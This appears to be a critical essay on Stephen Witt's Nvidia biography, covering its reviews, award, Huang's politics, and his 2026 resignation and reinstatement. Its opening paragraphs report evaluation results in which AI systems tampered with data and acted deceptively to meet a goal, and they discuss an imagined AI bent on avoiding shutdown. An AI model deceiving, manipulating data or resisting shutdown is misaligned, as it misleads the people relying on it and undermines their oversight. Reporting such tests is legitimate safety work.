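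Witt tried to do that in the *New York Times* essay, which appeared six months after the book. He set the philosophers aside and interviewed people who test AI systems for a living. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which an AI advises a fictional company that wants both high profits and low emissions. In 1 to 5% of cases, the AI tampered with the data to favour one goal over the other. In a separate test, Hobbhahn told GPT-5 that a single goal was its "sole measure of success", and it acted deceptively more than 20% of the time.

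METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, told Witt that this length was doubling about every seven months, and lately every four. Based on the slower trend, he expected the best systems to complete some eight-hour tasks by about autumn 2026. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

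Witt then imagined someone telling a powerful AI that its only goal was to avoid being turned off. He concluded that the argument over whether AI could wipe out humanity was finished: "It could." This goes further than his evidence. He combined results from separate tests, and no system had shown all the abilities the scenario needs. He cited a virus Stanford scientists had designed with AI, but they made it to attack *E. coli* bacteria. He also attached conditions, including access to a pathogen laboratory and "enough intelligence", and the experts are mostly arguing about whether anyone will ever meet them. One of his interviewees, Leonard Tang, was more worried that AI is sometimes too dumb to understand what it is doing.

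The essay still makes a better case for The Fear than the book does, because it gives a sceptic specific claims to check. Witt told TechStuff a month later that he had heard of no safeguard that comforted him. He said that companies and countries were racing each other, and he expected it would take a big accident to make people see the danger. But he thought AI might cure diseases and bring an age of prosperity if people could control it. His own experience of it had been mostly good. It saved him a lot of time on research and fact-checking, though he worried that it was making him a worse writer.

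## Reviews, the Financial Times award and Huang's resignation

Most reviewers liked *The Thinking Machine*, and several came away liking Huang too. In November 2026, nineteen months after the book came out, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an extramarital affair. The board reinstated him eleven days later. The episode exposed weaknesses in the book's portrait of Huang that few reviewers had noticed, and Witt has since taken back part of that portrait.

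### What reviewers liked

In her *New York Times* review, reprinted in Business Standard, Notopoulos calls the book "lively". She thinks office rows, however entertaining, couldn't tell the story of Nvidia's rise, because what mattered was a series of engineering feats. She says Witt does "a decent job" of drawing readers into those feats.

Rory Cellan-Jones, a former BBC technology correspondent, found the book "enthralling". In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero* (2026), he recommends it as a primer on AI as well as a business story. He picks out Witt's account of how Google at first failed to see the importance of the transformer.

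The Claremont Review of Books finds that Tae Kim's *The Nvidia Way* explains the technology with a little more economy and detail, while Witt better conveys how unlikely Huang's bet was to succeed. It prefers Witt on Huang's character and Kim on how Huang runs the company, for example by making people present their ideas on a whiteboard so that nobody can hide a weak proposal behind polished slides.

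The reviewers' warmth towards Huang is less informative. Notopoulos saw him as a "kinder, less evil version" of Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, and Cellan-Jones thought he seemed kind "deep down". Both knew Huang largely through Witt, so their agreement adds little to Witt's evidence.

### The Financial Times award

Witt won the Business Book of the Year award on 3 December 2025. The investment company Schroders sponsors the prize, which dates from 2005. According to Shelf Awareness' *Awards*, Witt received £30,000 and each of the five runners-up received £10,000.

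Andrew Hill, the *Financial Times* journalist who organises the prize, described the competition to Roell, in *The Best Business Books of 2025*. Publishers entered more than 500 books. About half of the sixteen on the longlist had something to do with technology, and the organisers had to make sure that the rest did not. Most of the shortlist dealt with economic rivalry between countries:

- Eva Dou's *House of Huawei* is about the Chinese telecoms company and its founder, Ren Zhengfei.
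- Edward Fishman's *Chokepoints* is a history of economic sanctions by a former State Department official.
- Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends* asks why innovative societies stall.
- *Abundance*, by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, argues that well-meant regulation has held America back.
- Dan Wang's *Breakneck* contrasts a China run by engineers with an America run by lawyers.

Dou's book was the closest to Witt's, since both tell a company's story through a founder. Kim's was eligible too, because the award was open to books published from 16 November 2024. It did not reach the shortlist, though its publisher may not have entered it.

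Richard Oldfield, the chief executive of Schroders, praised the book's "rigorous research, outstanding writing" and relevance. Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*, said it "explores brilliantly the motivation" of Huang. Her praise is harder to accept, because Huang would tell Witt little about his motives. Witt shows very well how Huang behaves under pressure but explains less well why someone so rich still works every waking hour.

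Hill told Roell that one of the criteria is whether a book will stand the test of time, and that this comes up more often with AI books than with books on almost any other subject. The usual worry is that advances in the technology will make them outdated. Witt's history of the chips has held up well, and his description of Huang was the first part to become outdated.

### Founder worship and the price of access

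The least impressed readers object to the book's genre. *Illusions of the Thinking Machine*, a blog post by someone who used to install Nvidia's cards for researchers, calls it "another great Silicon Valley man history". The blogger found it breathless and "slightly hagiographical, but that could be the price of access". The technology columnist John Naughton also places it in a "great man" genre prone to founder worship, but calls this portrait "warts and all".

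Naughton's two remarks are compatible, because a biographer can describe a founder's faults in full and still present them as part of the reason for his success. O'Malley (2026), a psychotherapist, comes close to doing this in *The dark side of Jensen Huang's genius*, which asks whether the qualities that made Huang difficult to work for also made Nvidia what it is, and compares him with Steve Jobs. Many bosses shout at people without building a company like Nvidia, but few of them become the subject of biographies. Biographies also tend to leave out the wider causes that Surowiecki stressed.

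The suspicion about access is harder to test. Witt's decision to end the book with the outburst is weaker evidence of his independence than it looks, since he already had all his interviews and little to lose. But he also used damaging material from a co-founder and court files, and there is no sign that he suppressed anything serious. He is more likely to have erred by believing what people told him.

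Kim gives a harsher account than Witt of what happens to employees who disappoint Huang. According to the Claremont reviewer, Kim describes an "up or out" system in which people either win regular promotions or get "pushed out to make room for someone with greater potential". In Witt's account, Huang almost never fires anyone. In 2008, after a design flaw in a graphics chip led to mass returns and a fall in the share price, Huang berated the chip's architect in the company cafeteria in front of more than a hundred executives, but kept him on.

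Both accounts could be true if Nvidia pushes people out without formally firing them, by making it clear that they have no future there. But a strict up-or-out rule would be hard to reconcile with the many employees who have stayed for decades. Witt relied heavily on these veterans, and people who left after a year or two are harder to find and may remember the company differently. Figures on how many employees leave each year, and why, would help resolve this better than more anecdotes would. Even in Witt's account, "almost never" has to exclude layoffs, since Huang laid off most of the staff after Nvidia's first chip failed.

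### A footnote about Trump

Witt wrote that, as far as he could tell, Huang had "never offered a single political opinion about anything" in forty years. He also looked for political donations by Huang or his wife and found none. The first claim was too strong, because Huang had given opinions on immigration policy and export restrictions. Witt could more safely have said that Huang kept out of party politics.

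Huang later stopped keeping out of politics. In a footnote to the later edition, Witt records that Huang and Donald Trump appeared in public together at least six times in 2025. Nvidia helped to pay for Trump's new ballroom at the White House, and on Joe Rogan's podcast Huang called the president "incredible" and spoke of his "genius". Cellan-Jones had just read the original passage with relief, thinking he had finally found a technology billionaire who would not court Trump. He wrote that nobody had ever fallen so fast in his estimation. He concluded that Huang was not being honest, because the only other explanation he saw was that Huang was "dumb as a rock".

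That conclusion goes too far, because it depends on knowing what Huang privately thinks of Trump. In an April 2026 interview in *Jensen Huang is a Family Man* (Pogue, 2026), Witt said his impression was that Huang liked Trump. He also called Huang an engineer with no ideology, and as evidence pointed out that Huang, almost alone in Silicon Valley, seemed to favour a proposed California tax on billionaires.

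Commercial need explains the change better than a hidden conviction would. Witt told Pogue that Huang had persuaded Trump to relax the restrictions on selling Nvidia's chips to China. The Claremont reviewer notes that Huang called Trump's tariffs "incredible" and "bold" while arguing that America should not shut its own chip companies out of China. These positions don't show much of a political philosophy, but they are what one would expect from someone who needs the president's permission to sell chips. Huang had little to gain from politics when Nvidia mostly sold cards to gamers, and Witt seems to have mistaken his silence in those years for part of his character.

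The Claremont reviewer warned earlier than most that the relentless pursuit of goals that makes people like Huang excellent also makes them "chafe against the bounds of allegiance to their country".

### The resignation and the return

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Huang had had an affair with a Chinese business executive whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Reports of two more affairs followed, one with a senior Nvidia employee. The Straits Times' *Whatever. I don't care* (2026) reports that Huang denied the allegations for weeks, then admitted to an affair and resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress became interim chief executive.

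Much about the case is still disputed. Tsai (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, complains of thin sourcing and says he has seen conflicting information about whether the woman was a spy and whether Nvidia broke any export rules.

The board rejected Huang's first offer to come back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him, stating that it was now satisfied with his candour. The same directors had found his candour lacking twelve days earlier (Tian, 2026, *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*). Trump had publicly called for the reinstatement the night before the vote, and he said afterwards, "I believe my intervention was very important" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). So the friendship that Witt had covered in a footnote apparently helped to decide who would run Nvidia.

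According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump also cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had nothing to show Huang had broken the law. However, a committee of independent directors is continuing its own investigation, and when Huang returned, three committees of the House of Representatives were due to interview him.

Two parts of the book's portrait look different after this, the first being Huang's composure. Witt portrays Huang as calmest in a crisis, but the *Straits Times* report describes him as "broken and shattered" in his last hours in the job, saying "whatever" and "I don't care". He may well be calm only in business crises.

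The evidence mostly supports Witt's other belief, that "Jensen is NVIDIA". When Witt asked Huang about a successor, he found that Huang had around sixty people reporting to him and no clear deputy. The company had no succession plan when Huang left. Its shares fell nearly 15% in the two weeks after the first report, though some of that must reflect fear of an export investigation rather than the loss of Huang. Eleven days was too short to show whether Nvidia could manage without him.

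### From "family man" to "fooled me"

In the April interview, which Pogue recorded for a television report that never aired, Witt was asked whether Huang was one of the last good technology billionaires. Witt largely agreed, saying that Huang had already been through his midlife crisis and, unlike Musk, "really is a family man". He also said that Huang made "no attempt to hide the real Jensen from the media".

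Seven months later Witt said nearly the opposite. Outlook India's *'Quite arrogant'* (2026) reports an opinion piece in which he dismissed Huang's family-man image as an "act". "He fooled everybody, he certainly fooled me," Witt told Hoo at a literary festival in Singapore on 13 November (*Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder's 'cult of personality'*, 2026). While researching the book, he had asked the people around Huang about infidelity, and they had said nothing. He now thought they were making so much money from being close to Huang that "they just had no incentive to tell the truth".

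This argument has some merit. Witt had told Pogue he had read that half of Nvidia's employees were worth more than $25 million, and much of that wealth would depend on the share price, and so on Huang. But the same circle still told Witt about the screaming. They could present it as a result of high standards, and it was hardly a secret, since Huang did it in front of dozens of people. Far fewer people witness an affair, so some of those who said nothing about one may simply not have known.

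The book contrasts Huang's stable marriage with Musk's many children by several women, and reviewers repeated the contrast. Witt can't be blamed for missing anything that happened after his story ends in mid-2024. But if he asked about infidelity and nobody would answer, he could justifiably say only that he had found no sign of trouble, because silence, whatever the reason for it, is not evidence of a happy marriage.

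Witt's November statements need as much caution as his April ones. He told Hoo there was "no way" Huang had failed to understand that the executive was running a smuggling operation. In that interview he based this on China's well-known ambitions in AI and offered no inside knowledge. He also thought it unlikely that even Huang's most loyal lieutenants would rally behind him. Yusof (2026), in *Jensen Huang after Nvidia*, reports that Witt told the festival audience Huang's motivation "might be shot" and that he might never be a chief executive again. Witt also suggested there that Huang's love for his wife was genuine, which fits awkwardly with the claim that the family man was an act.

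Eight days after Yusof's article appeared, Huang was back at headquarters, where his employees gave him a standing ovation. In The Straits Times' *I can see why Jensen Huang was irreplaceable* (2026), Witt wrote that he too would have voted to reinstate Huang, though he had not forgiven him. Witt imagined the top executives exchanging glances before they joined in the applause. The essay doesn't contradict what he said in Singapore about Huang's character, since someone can be both deceitful and irreplaceable, but it does suggest that the mood of that week strongly influenced his predictions there.

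### What the book had already seen

Witt and Kim had both written about Huang's harsh treatment of his staff before the *New York Times* reported on it on 20 November. Kim described Huang's belief that everyone can learn when one person is reprimanded in public. The newspaper, drawing on more than a dozen current and former employees, reported that Huang had long used humiliation as a management tool. The employees said he insulted people in front of colleagues and insisted it was good for them. O'Malley notes that Huang's spokesman disputed the allegations.

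Witt had also noticed the devotion around Huang, telling Pogue in April that there was "a cult-leader aspect to Jensen". He explained it kindly, saying that Huang, unlike most prophets, made predictions that came true, and that his engineers believed they were making history. By November Witt was using the "cult of personality" to explain Huang's fall. Forster (2026), in *Biographer Reveals Fatal Flaw Behind Trumpy Billionaire's Fall*, quotes him telling NPR that Huang doesn't really listen to anyone and had come to think himself untouchable. Witt had learned of the affair in the meantime, but in April he already knew most of the facts about how Huang ran Nvidia.

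Witt had the material for a more sceptical portrait when he wrote the book. He knew that Huang's executives feared their boss, were getting very rich, and would not answer questions on at least one subject. But he did not consider often enough what their fear might keep them from telling him.
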